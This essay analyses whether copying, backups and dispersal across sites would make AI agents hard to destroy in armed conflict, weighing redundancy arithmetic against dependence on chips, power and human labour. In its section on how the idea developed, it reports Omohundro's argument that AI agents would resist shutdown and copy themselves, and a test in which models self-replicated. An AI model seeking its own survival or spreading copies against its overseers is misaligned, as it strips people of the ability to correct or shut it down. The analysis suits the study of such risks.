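# Backups, copying and dispersal as defenses for digital minds and infrastructure

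## What copying, backup and dispersal mean in a conflict

An AI system is software, so whoever holds it can copy it, store the copies and run them in several places at once, which nobody can do with a human being. Writers on AI disagree about whether this difference would make an opponent made of software far harder to destroy in a war than one made of people, and about what an attacker who knew of the difference would do.

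Suppose a human commander works in one building and an AI system directs the opposing forces from another. At six in the evening, missiles destroy both buildings and kill the commander. Her deputy takes over with the same training and her written orders, but without her memory. Engineers in a second city load yesterday's copy of the AI system onto new machines, and by ten that night it is directing forces again. The attack didn't permanently remove the AI system from command, but it left the system's forces without direction for four hours and erased most of a day's plans, which in some wars would be enough to make the attack a success.

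The AI system in this case is a digital agent, which is an AI system or emulated human mind that runs as software and pursues goals. An emulated mind, which nobody has built, would be a simulation of one person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. The agent directs an AI faction, which is a side in a conflict whose decisions or forces depend mainly on AI systems. An AI faction may or may not have human principals, the people on whose behalf the systems act. A state whose generals have handed most of their command to software would count as an AI faction, and so would a group of digital agents with no human principals.

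### What has to be copied

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, a file of learned numbers, along with code that loads the weights, does the calculations and connects the model to its sensors, messages and weapons. Producing the weights through training is slow and expensive, but once they exist, copying them is like copying any other large file.

A model's weights and code are enough to start a new instance, which is one running copy of the model on particular hardware, but restoring an instance that missiles destroyed also requires its state. State is what an instance has accumulated since it started, such as memories, plans and cryptographic keys, and the weights do not contain it. A weapon or a distant unit can use the keys to tell a genuine order from a forged one.

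A month-old copy of the weights and code is as good as a new one unless someone has retrained the model since, but a saved state goes out of date within minutes. Two instances that start from the same weights at dawn will differ by noon if one has spent the morning on naval reports and the other on fuel supplies. The engineers in the second city can therefore recover the whole model, but they recover the agent only as it was when its state was last saved. In a war, the missing part may be the most valuable, because it can include where the units are now, what an ally recently promised, and which enemy movement turned out to be a feint.

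Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on whether advanced AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years, discusses a similar drawback. An institution might want to reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested version so that their goals do not drift. Forethought considers the reset itself trivial, but concedes that an institution cannot constantly reset every system and still act competently, because acting in the world requires learning about it. The institution in that discussion chooses which system to reset and when, whereas an enemy who destroys a running instance forces a reset at a time the enemy chooses.

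An agent restarted from a backup has all its old abilities, but it has no authority over anything if its only set of keys was in the destroyed building. Keeping a set at every site reduces that risk, but a thief then needs to break into only the worst-guarded site.

### Backups, replicas and the time to recover

A backup is a stored copy that does not run and is only as current as its last update. A replica is a running copy that is kept synchronized with others so that it can take over at once. A backup needs a disk and a safe place to keep it, while a replica needs a second set of machines, the electricity to run them and a constant link to the first set. Everything sent over that link reaches the replica, including errors, but does not reach a backup on a disconnected disk.

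Engineers have planned for the loss of buildings for decades, and they set two targets for recovery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both in its contingency planning guide for federal computer systems. The recovery point objective is the point in time before the disruption to which an organization can recover its data, so it sets how much recent data the organization can tolerate losing. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can be unavailable before the effect on everything that relies on it becomes unacceptable. Planners set both targets in advance, and the losses in a real attack may exceed them.

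For a commander, the lost state and the downtime add up. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the last backup finished at midnight. The missiles at 18:00 destroy eighteen hours of state, and the restart takes another four hours. At 22:00 the agent resumes with information about the war that is twenty-two hours old, because it also missed everything that happened during the outage. In general, if operators make a backup every *T* hours and a restart takes *R* hours, an attack at a random time leaves the agent on average *T*/2 + *R* hours behind events. An enemy who knows the schedule will strike just before the next backup, which brings the delay close to *T* + *R*. With daily backups and a four-hour restart, the delay is sixteen hours on average and twenty-eight at worst. Catching up takes more time, and NIST tells planners to allow for reprocessing data as well as restoring the system.

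Operators can reduce both terms by spending more. NIST weighs the cost of an outage, which grows with its length, against the cost of recovery equipment, which grows as the permitted outage gets shorter. Tape backup is cheap and a fully mirrored system is expensive, and the best balance differs from one organization to the next. US government agencies must have their essential functions running within twelve hours and be able to continue them from an alternate site for up to thirty days. A ministry can tolerate a twelve-hour gap, but for a commander in a missile exchange, the war could be over by then. Unlike the ordinary disruptions in NIST's guide, such as power cuts, disk failures and fires, an enemy would also deliberately attack the alternate site.

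Dispersal means placing copies at sites that one event is unlikely to destroy together. Whether copies count as dispersed depends on the event. Two disks in one city give good protection against a failed drive but none against a nuclear weapon. Cost also limits dispersal, as the American strategist Wohlstetter (1958) explained in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. Writing about bomber bases, he argued that a defender has to compare the cost of building and running one more base with the enemy's much lower cost of delivering one more weapon, so dispersal as the main defense is worth its cost only up to a point.

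His comparison gives different results for stored copies and running copies. An extra disk costs far less than the missile needed to destroy it, so a defender can scatter backups almost freely. But a data center that can run a large model at full speed may cost far more than the missile. A faction can therefore store its data in a thousand places but be able to run the agent in only ten.

### Three things that "survival" can mean

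Much of the disagreement about digital agents comes from using one word for three conditions: the data still exist, the agent is running, and the faction can still act and fight.

A backup disk in a disused mine preserves an agent's data, but the agent can't think or decide anything until someone connects the disk to suitable machines. If no such machines are left, it never will. An agent in a bunker with its own generator is still running, but it can't send orders to its forces if the attack has cut every cable and aerial. For the faction to act, orders have to reach units that accept them and still have fuel and ammunition.

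A later condition can sometimes hold when an earlier one fails. A faction can fight on for a while with no agent running, for example, if its drones have standing orders or human officers step in. Human armies have always depended on similar arrangements. The dead commander in the invented case has no backup, but her army survives because a rule determines her successor. NIST lists an order of succession and the delegation of authority among the standard elements of a government continuity plan. Software therefore has a very large advantage over people in preserving a particular mind, but its advantage in keeping that mind's side able to fight may be much smaller.

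Someone who wants to put a number on the third condition should not simply count the sites that are left. Paul Baran saw this when he designed communication networks meant to work after an enemy attack. In RAND's *On Distributed Communications*, which the American research institute published, his measure of survivability is the percentage of stations that survive the attack and also remain connected to the largest single group of survivors. Smaller isolated groups count as ineffective. Baran called this a conservative measure of whether the survivors can operate together as a coherent entity. Suppose a faction has ten sites and loses three, and the cut lines split the other seven into groups of four and three. Seventy percent of the sites are intact, but Baran's measure gives forty. (These numbers are invented.)

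### Strikes and deterrence

The missiles in the opening case were a decapitation strike, an attack meant to disable an opponent by destroying its leadership or command system. A first strike is instead meant to destroy the opponent's means of retaliation before the opponent can use them. An opponent that can still retaliate after a first strike has a second-strike capability.

The standard example is the ballistic missile submarine. If an attacker destroyed every missile silo and bomber base in the United States, the submarines on patrol would survive because the attacker could not find them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. A single surviving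 submarine might carry enough warheads to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

In *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, Wolfe (2026), the head of the US Navy's strategic weapons programs, told Congress that fourteen submarines carry about 70 percent of the country's deployed nuclear warheads and called them the most survivable part of its arsenal. He was defending their budget, but the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy made the same judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* quotes the review as saying that submarines on patrol are "at present, virtually undetectable". Only some of the boats are at sea at any moment, so an attack that caught the others in port would leave well under 70 percent of the warheads. Wolfe also said that the Navy relies on a handful of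 shore sites in Georgia, Washington State and Florida to process the missiles and fit out the boats. If an attacker destroyed those sites, the boats at sea could still retaliate, but the Navy would struggle to sustain the force.

A hidden copy of a digital agent is hard to find, like a submarine, but a disk has no equivalent of the submarine's reactor, crew and missiles. A closer match would be a concealed site with its own machines, power supply, keys and links to weapons. Such a site is expensive to build and much harder to hide than a disk.

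Retaliation also requires more than surviving an attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Backups help with survival and, if a restart is quick enough, with the decision, but not with the other four. Wohlstetter added that the attacker can study the defender's performance at every hurdle and choose when to strike.

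Decapitation and first strikes overlap when they target the decision to launch or its communication. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to undermine a second strike in the same 80,000 Hours interview: destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or build missile defenses good enough to make the threat empty. Disabling the networks would make the weapons unusable even though they were intact.

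Replicas and backups can help deter attacks, either by denial, which means making an attack fail, or by punishment, which means threatening harm in return. A replica that takes over within a second provides denial against a decapitation strike, because the attacker uses up missiles and the defender's command continues as before. If the replica also controls surviving weapons, it can retaliate. A backup in a vault provides weaker denial, because the attacker still gains some hours, and it poses no threat of retaliation until someone starts it up.

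### Where the two views part

On one view, a digital agent with enough dispersed copies is almost impossible to destroy, because it can be restored from any copy an attacker misses. Forethought similarly writes that AI systems stored redundantly in many places would not be vulnerable to accidents or assassinations, and that only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could wipe out an institution built from them.

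The opposing view is that a digital agent is still as vulnerable as the chips, power stations, cables and factories it depends on, because a copy can't act unless it can run. This infrastructure is bulky and slow to replace, and the agent's side may not control it. NIST makes a similar point about ordinary government computers, which depend on electric power and telecommunications that their operators may not control.

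The two views are partly about different things. The first is strongest on whether the data still exist, and the second on whether the agent runs and its faction fights. But they also differ on whether an enemy, or a single event, could reach every copy. Forethought's exception for "intelligent action" looks small in its own main scenario, where an institution has no military rival and can suppress threats before they grow. In a war between two armed factions, the exception covers the whole conflict. The views also differ on how much working hardware would be left after a serious attack, how soon anyone could replace it, and whether forces in the field would obey an agent restored with old memories and perhaps without its keys.

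Unlike digital minds, people cannot be backed up, but they live spread over whole countries, need no chip factories and have long practice in replacing dead leaders. Even if copies make an agent very hard to kill, it is unclear whether an attacker would give up or decide to hit everything at once.

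## The case that dispersed copies make a digital agent almost impossible to destroy

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the fullest argument that software could outlast almost any disaster, in their Forethought essay on lock-in. The essay is mainly about lock-in rather than war, but an institution that lasts for millions of years has to survive every fire, coup and asteroid impact in that time. They assumed AI systems that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, so the institution would need no human staff. They argued only that such an institution is feasible, and mostly did not address how likely anyone is to build one.

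### From flipped bits to lost buildings

The argument starts with the smallest threats. Computer memory occasionally turns a stored 1 into a 0, and over a million years such errors would ruin any file that nobody checked. The simplest fix is to store several copies of each bit and use the majority value. Suppose, for illustration, that a stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between two checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong if at least two flip, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the majority is wrong about once in a hundred million.

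Forethought adds that better error-correcting codes need far less space than plain repetition. The noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, implies that for a long enough file, a modest proportion of extra storage can make the chance of an error as small as anyone likes. Running programs also need protection, because an early mistake in a calculation spreads to everything after it. To prevent this, the calculation can be split into steps, with each step run on several machines and the most common answer passed on. The number of machines per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much redundancy as a calculation of a million. Error correction keeps data and programs exactly as they were, but it doesn't stop an agent's goals from shifting as the agent learns.

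Redundancy within a single computer can't protect data from an event that destroys the whole machine, such as a meteor strike. Keeping copies at distant sites protects against most events of this size because most are local. They are also rare and easy to detect, so an institution can usually replace a destroyed copy from an intact one elsewhere. It loses the information only if every site is destroyed before it can replace any of them.

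The essay then extends the point from data to everything else the institution needs to recover, including its AI systems and physical resources. This claim is much stronger than the one about data, and making it true would cost much more, because every site would need its own power, spare chips and repair machinery.

Besides surviving accidents and assassins, a dispersed AI leader would not age, though this may help a regime less than it seems. The essay cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if aging disappeared, so most dictators must lose power for other reasons.

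The only natural threats left are global ones. Forethought cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of ending human civilization this century. If that rate held for a million years, the chance of such a disaster would be about 63 percent, so the claim of million-year stability depends on software being much hardier than people. A good reason to expect this is that asteroids and supervolcanoes become global disasters mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and then the animals that depend on them. An AI civilization could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared, and it would be immune to biological pandemics. An asteroid large enough to melt the Earth's surface would still destroy everything, but such impacts are far rarer.

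### The exception for intelligent action

The essay makes exceptions for global catastrophes and intelligent action. Unlike an earthquake, an enemy chooses its targets. It looks for the sites that earlier attacks missed and can time its attacks to hit several sites at once.

Forethought assumes that the institution has no military or economic rival, so it could defend itself against hostile people by producing as many loyal AI systems as it liked and using them to watch everyone else. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about ten dollars an hour, and Forethought expects the price to fall, so even one AI watcher for every person might be affordable. The institution could then stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or writing a computer virus aimed at its systems.

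Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe this part of the case as solid, and given the starting assumption it probably is. The main uncertainty they admit is cybersecurity, since a single hack might cause trouble all over the world if power is very centralized. An AI faction at war has a worse version of this problem because it can't inspect the enemy's laboratories or forbid the enemy to write viruses. In war, the case supports only the narrower claim that dispersal defeats accidents and any attack that leaves at least one good copy and enough time to use it.

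### How the idea developed

Engineers worked out how dispersal protects networks long before anyone applied the idea to minds. In his 1964 work at RAND, Baran simulated attacks in which each station of a communication network had a fixed chance of being destroyed. He found that a network with about three times the minimum number of links would keep nearly all its surviving stations in contact, even after very heavy damage. No single station had to be especially strong, so engineers could build a very reliable network from cheap, unreliable parts.

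The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, explained why a digital agent might arrange such protection for itself. He started from the rational agent of economics, which scores possible futures with a utility function and picks the action with the best expected score. A chess program might score a future by the number of games it wins. In almost any future where someone erases the program, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent erasure even if its programmer never thought about survival. Changing its utility function would be just as bad by its current standards, because everything it did afterward would serve some other end. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to copy their utility functions and lock the copies in safe places. Those copies would protect only the agent's goals, a small part of what an agent in a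 war would need to save.

Omohundro (2008), the paper that made the argument well known, applied it to a chess robot that would resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, responded to the suggestion that designers could simply put barriers in the way, arguing that a capable system would treat a barrier as another problem to solve.

Copying became more prominent as Omohundro developed his theory. In 2007 it was one means of self-preservation, but *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013) lists replication as a separate drive, alongside self-protection, efficiency and resource acquisition. A later blog post by Omohundro argues that an agent should copy itself if doing so lets it play more chess, a reason unrelated to self-preservation. Such copying also makes the agent harder to destroy, but only as a side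 effect. The agent will put its copies wherever computing is cheapest, which may well be a few very large data centers.

All of this is much stronger evidence about what an agent would try to do than about whether it would succeed. Current systems have some of the necessary skills. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60 percent of its self-replication tests, but it considered an attempt unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

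Omohundro left open whether attackers or defenders would have the upper hand, calling it a critical question that people were only beginning to understand. He suggested one defense that doesn't require the agent to survive. A weak system could scramble its energy supply, keep the key to itself, and destroy the key if a stronger system took over. The stronger system would gain nothing from conquest, so it would do better to trade. This works only against an enemy that wants the energy, and wouldn't deter one that simply wants to destroy the weaker system.

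*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, an essay on the blog Splitting Infinity, makes a more optimistic case from history. It argues that if offense usually won, nations would attack one another constantly, yet most times and places have been peaceful. But one of its main modern examples is nuclear weapons, which keep the peace by threatening retaliation. They don't protect any particular building from a missile, so the example gives little reason to expect a given data center to survive an attack. The essay more usefully suggests spreading a single computation over several servers, so that no one failure stops it. In the extreme version, encryption lets separate parties do a calculation together without knowing its contents. This makes the computation slower, and it might be too slow for an agent commanding a battle.

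Sotala (2012) argues in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that copies of one mind could have the same goals and no interest in their own survival, because losing one copy would not seriously threaten their shared purpose. A person copied into software might likewise accept deletion as long as other copies lived on. Such a group could sacrifice members in ways that few human armies could. This attitude matters for any claim that the agent has survived, since a copy that cares about its own continuation would not be consoled by a backup.

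Sotala also identified hardware as the limit on the number of copies, much as food and medicine limit a human population. He roughly estimated that a mind able to commandeer as many computers as the most successful criminals of the day could run about 12,000 copies of itself. The estimate assumed that home computers were a hundred times more powerful than those of 2012 and that the mind needed fairly little computing power. If either assumption is wrong, the number of copies changes in proportion.

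The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sotala used, argued that employers would copy the cheapest capable mind until wages fell to the cost of running the hardware, and that billions of minds might fit in the volume of one skyscraper. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes this economy in detail and places most emulated people in a few very dense cities. Such a population would have an enormous number of copies but very little dispersal. Minds that can live anywhere may still crowd together to work and communicate faster, and an agent that wants to survive a war would have to give up some of that speed to spread out.

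### How fast the odds fall

Suppose an attack destroys each copy with probability *p*, and the fate of one copy has no bearing on the fate of the others. The chance that the attack destroys all *n* copies is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. If each copy has an even chance and there are ten of them, the attacker gets them all about once in a thousand tries. (The numbers here and in the rest of the arithmetic are invented.)

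| Number of copies | Each lost with probability 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 34.9% | 90.4% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.5% | 60.5% |
| 500 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.7% |

The table shows the chance that every copy is lost. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of fifty independent copies, the chance of destroying them all is only 0.5 percent. To have an even chance of destroying all fifty, the attacker needs about a 98.6 percent chance against each one. With a thousand copies, the figure is about 99.93 percent. This is the arithmetic behind the phrase "almost impossible to destroy". Each extra copy costs the defender about the same as the last one, but it raises the success rate the attacker needs against every copy.

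The chance *p* that an attacker destroys a given copy is the chance of finding it multiplied by the chance of destroying it once found. If the attacker finds nine copies in ten, *p* can't rise above 90 percent, however good the missiles are. Secrecy may protect the copies better than thick concrete, provided that the attacker has to find the sites one at a time and can't, for example, capture a list of them.

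The formula gives the chance that at least one copy survives, but a faction usually needs more than one. Suppose the fifty copies in the earlier example are running when the 90 percent attack comes, and the faction needs at least five of them to direct its forces. Five is the average number of survivors, but the chance that five or more survive is only about 57 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for at least one. The attack would almost certainly fail to erase the agent, but it would have about a 43 percent chance of leaving the faction unable to direct its forces.

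### Repair

Forethought's argument also relies on replacing lost copies, which over long periods matters more than the number of copies at the start. Suppose there are four copies, and each has a one in a thousand chance per day of being destroyed by an accident. If nobody replaces them, the last copy is gone after 5.7 years on average. If someone replaces every lost copy within the day, the data disappear only when all four copies fail on the same day, which has a one in a trillion chance of happening on any given day. The chance that this ever happens over a million years is about 0.04 percent.

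In a war, losses come much faster and repair is harder. Suppose each copy produces new copies at an average rate *b* while the enemy destroys each existing copy at an average rate *d*. Biologists use the same model for small populations. If *d* is at least as high as *b*, the copies eventually die out, however many there were at the start. If *b* is higher, the chance that they ever die out is (*d*/*b*)ⁿ, where *n* is the starting number of copies. With ten copies and replacement twice as fast as destruction, that chance is about 0.1 percent, the same as for a single attack that each of ten copies has an even chance of surviving. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of machines to run new copies, but a long war would use up the spare ones.

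Suppose an attacker can fire a fixed number of missiles per day at a faction with fifty sites, each of which can set up another every ten days. The faction gains five sites a day at first, so an attacker who destroys four a day falls further behind. An attacker who destroys eight a day wins in about ten days, because each lost site also reduces the rate of repair, but has to destroy about 78 sites to do it. If the same attacker could save up the missiles and hit every site within an hour, destroying fifty would be enough. Repair makes a slow campaign close to hopeless below a certain rate of fire, but it also gives the attacker a strong incentive to strike all the sites at once.

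### Fragments in place of full copies

Erasure coding takes less storage than keeping many full copies. It turns the data into *n* fragments, any *k* of which can rebuild the whole. For example, a starting height and a slope determine a straight line. To protect those two numbers, an engineer can calculate the line's height at thirty different points and send one height to each of thirty sites. Any two heights are enough to redraw the line and recover both numbers, so she can lose twenty-eight sites without losing any data. To protect ten numbers, she uses a curve that any ten of its points determine, which gives a 10-of-30 code. Real systems apply the same idea to files of any size, using a form of arithmetic that avoids rounding errors.

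Each fragment in a 10-of-30 code is a tenth the size of the original, so all thirty take up as much space as three full copies. Whether the fragments or the full copies are safer depends on how bad the attack is.

| Chance that each site survives | Data survive with 3 full copies | Data survive with a 10-of-30 code |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97.3% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 87.5% | about 98% |
| 38% | about 76% | about 76% |
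| 20% | about 49% | about 6% |

The code protects better than full copies against light damage and much worse against heavy damage. The two methods are about equal when each site has a 38 percent chance of surviving. If each site has an even chance, about fifteen of the thirty fragments survive, well above the ten needed to rebuild. If the chance is one in five, only about six survive, which is too few. Three full copies are less predictable because they depend on only three sites, but any one surviving site is enough. Ordinary storage companies expect a few failures at a time, so coding suits them. A faction that expects an enemy to destroy four-fifths of its sites should prefer full copies.

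If storage is cheap enough, the faction can avoid the choice by putting a full copy at each of the thirty sites. This takes ten times as much space as the code, but if each site has a one in five chance of surviving, the data have a 99.9 percent chance of surviving.

In a war, coding also limits theft, because a thief who breaks into one site gets at most a tenth of the information instead of a full copy. But it makes repair harder. A site that loses a full copy can replace it from any other site, while rebuilding one lost fragment with an ordinary code requires collecting ten others. An enemy who has cut most of the cables can make that impossible even if enough fragments still exist.

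A sensible faction might store full copies of the weights but coded fragments of the agent's state. The weights rarely change, so it can put them on thirty disks once and leave them there. The state changes every minute, and sending every update in full to thirty sites takes ten times as much traffic as sending coded fragments. If an attack then leaves each site with a one in five chance of surviving, the weights almost certainly survive, but the latest state has only a 6 percent chance, so the agent would probably have to restart from an older state.

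## The case that digital agents remain as vulnerable as their hardware

A stored model can't act, so what a faction can do in a war depends on how many instances it can keep running. The machines that run them need power, cooling, repairs and eventually replacement, and people still supply nearly all of that.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that tests AI models, defined a self-sufficient AI population in a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. No such population exists today. Cotra was writing about AI takeover, and she pointed out that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also cause their own collapse. A less drastic form of this dependence on humans applies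 in war, where a digital agent is also harmed if the people who maintain its machines die, flee or refuse to work.

### From a file to a force

A model with one trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter and fits on a pocket-sized drive. But the processor has to read through the weights to produce each word. If a laptop reads them from the drive at five gigabytes a second (an invented figure) and every word requires the whole file, it produces one word every 200 seconds. A 400-word order would take about 22 hours, so the agent would be running, but too slowly to command anything.

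AI chips avoid this problem by holding the weights in very fast memory beside the processor. AMD lists 288 gibibytes of such memory for its MI355X chip, which comes eight to a server. Together, the eight chips hold more than two terabytes and can read the trillion-parameter file about 64 times a second, so one current server is enough to run the model.

Some models are already larger. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains how to run a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of the parameters take half a byte each and the rest take more, so the file is about 1.56 terabytes. Only 16 of the model's 896 specialized parts work on any one word, but the server must hold them all because the next word may need different ones. According to vLLM, which makes software for running models, Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips. With B200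 chips, it needs at least sixteen, or two servers. Moonshot has published the weights, so an attacker has little hope of erasing every copy, but anyone who wants to use them in a war still has to find a server that can run them.

A million instances can run on fewer than a million servers, because one loaded set of weights can serve many instances at once, each with its own state. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI's hardware for running models in 2025 could support about seven million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could do at all. It put that hardware at about 480,000 H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 chip, and divided the amount of text it could produce in a day by the amount an AI system needs to match one person's working day. At that ratio, a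 million workers need roughly 70,000 H100 equivalents.

Epoch's 90 percent interval runs from 400,000 to 300 million workers, so a million workers could require anywhere from 1,600 to 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. It cost an estimated $35.8 billion, and its computing equipment can draw 946 megawatts. At the same cost and power per H100 equivalent, hardware for a million workers would cost a little over $2 billion and draw about 60 megawatts by the central estimate. At the high end of the range, a million workers would need slightly more than all of Colossus 2.

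Sharing hardware saves money, but it means each hit stops more agents. At Epoch's central ratio, an eight-chip H100 server runs more than a hundred digital workers, so a shell that destroys the server stops them all.

One or two servers can run the agent that makes a faction's decisions, while the digital analysts, programmers and drone pilots who carry them out may fill a data center. An attacker who destroyed every large data center would therefore cripple a faction that relied on a million digital workers, but would do much less damage to one in which a single agent directed human troops. The argument that digital agents are as vulnerable as their hardware is strongest for factions that have replaced most of their people with software.

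### Where the machines are

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google alone with about five million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. The developers of the leading models often own little of the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). An agent running on rented machines could lose them if their owner changed sides or shut them down.

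The machines are also concentrated geographically. The United States has more than 40 percent of the world's data centers, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 and then OpenAI's Abilene site, at about 824 megawatts. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 has about a twentieth of the 20 million H100 equivalents just mentioned, although the world total has grown since that estimate. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

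Sites this large are impossible to hide. Epoch finds them in commercial satellite images and permit records, and often works out their power from the cooling equipment outside. At Colossus 2 it counted 121 chillers in September 2025. But Epoch says data centers under about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and its central estimate is that a million digital workers would need only 60 megawatts. A military intelligence service has better tools than Epoch, but it would also have many more ordinary buildings to check.

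A faction doesn't need one of the largest data centers either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. By the same central estimate, that is enough for about a million workers.

### What the machines depend on

Electricity is the most immediate need. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), hardware on that scale requires over ten gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. A site with its own generators doesn't need the public grid, but it still needs fuel. Colossus 2 gets power from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, so an attacker could stop much of its work by hitting the turbines instead of the building that holds the chips.

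Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where it can release it into the air. Wrecking this equipment forces even undamaged chips to shut down. Chips also depend on the network links between them, more for training a model than for running one. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), by engineers mostly from Meta, describes training runs that spread about 100,000 chips over several buildings on one fast network. A faction that lost such a cluster could keep running its existing model on scattered servers, but it could no longer train a comparable new one, so in a long war its models would fall behind its enemy's.

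Replacing the chips themselves requires a long industrial chain. Cotra's post describes it, from the mines that produce very pure quartz, through silicon wafers and the lithography machines that print the circuits, to the buildings and power stations. She later debated the subject with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

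Cotra answered that companies have good reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, because chip production can't keep up with demand. A generally capable system might also work it out by trial and error. Both answers depend on automation that hasn't happened yet and that a war could interrupt.

Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Neither had counted, and Cotra said she would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number over time. Lee's examples suggest why the number might stay high. Even if machines do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the rest, and someone still has to climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable.

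In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that output in every major sector of the economy would fall to nothing without human workers, however much machinery was left. She expects AI systems to automate AI research first and the production of chips and power afterward. If she is right, digital agents will for a time be better than people at planning a war but still need people to keep their machines working.

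How much this matters depends on the faction. A state that has handed command to software still has its own engineers and miners, who also need industry to live. A group of digital agents with no human principals would have to pay, persuade or force people to do the work. Cotra noted that willing or coerced helpers might be enough if the work ever required only a few hundred or a few thousand people.

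Surviving most wars would also require less than self-sufficiency. Cotra's definition requires a population that can grow indefinitely, but a faction in a six-month war only needs its existing machines to last six months.

### Wearing out without replacement

Suppose a blockade cuts a faction off from new chips, and 9 percent of its working chips fail each year. The proportion still working after *t* years is 0.91^*t*, so about half are left after seven years.

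Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolated the 9 percent figure from 54 days in which Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips. Chip failures interrupted the training 148 times and memory faults 72 times. At that rate, a year of training would have about one interruption for every eleven chips.

Training can be interrupted without a chip dying. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training, cites ByteDance data in which restarting on the same hardware cleared 22.7 percent of failures. In a separate study of 256 chips, it cleared 73 percent. Meta's newer data also suggest a lower rate of chip faults. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, with just under a third caused by faults in the chips and their memory. At eight chips per server, those faults would affect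 about 3 percent of chips a year. But the same paper gives one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips, which implies almost three times as many interruptions per chip. If chip faults caused the same share of those, the yearly rate would be back at about 9 percent.

In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reports that more than 95 percent of the best-cooled chips in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, survived their first three years. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with NVIDIA's A100 chip, released in 2020. Goedecke also distinguishes a chip's physical life from its economic life. Companies scrap working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but a faction under siege would keep them.

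Some reported rates are far worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping models running through hardware failures, cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many cases needing vendor repair. The table shows how quickly each rate would halve a stock of hardware if nobody repaired or replaced anything.

| Basis of the rate | Loss per year | Time until half is gone |
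|---|---|---|
| Titan, best-cooled chips | under 2% | over 40 years |
| Meta, job on 32,000 chips | about 3% | about 20 years |
| Meta, Llama 3 training | about 9% | about 7 years |
| IBM, all hardware failures | 22% to 46% | 1 to 3 years |

None of these figures measures how many modern AI chips fail permanently. The Titan figure comes closest, but it describes older chips that drew less power. It seems reasonable to guess that a few percent fail permanently each year, which would be too slow to decide most wars.

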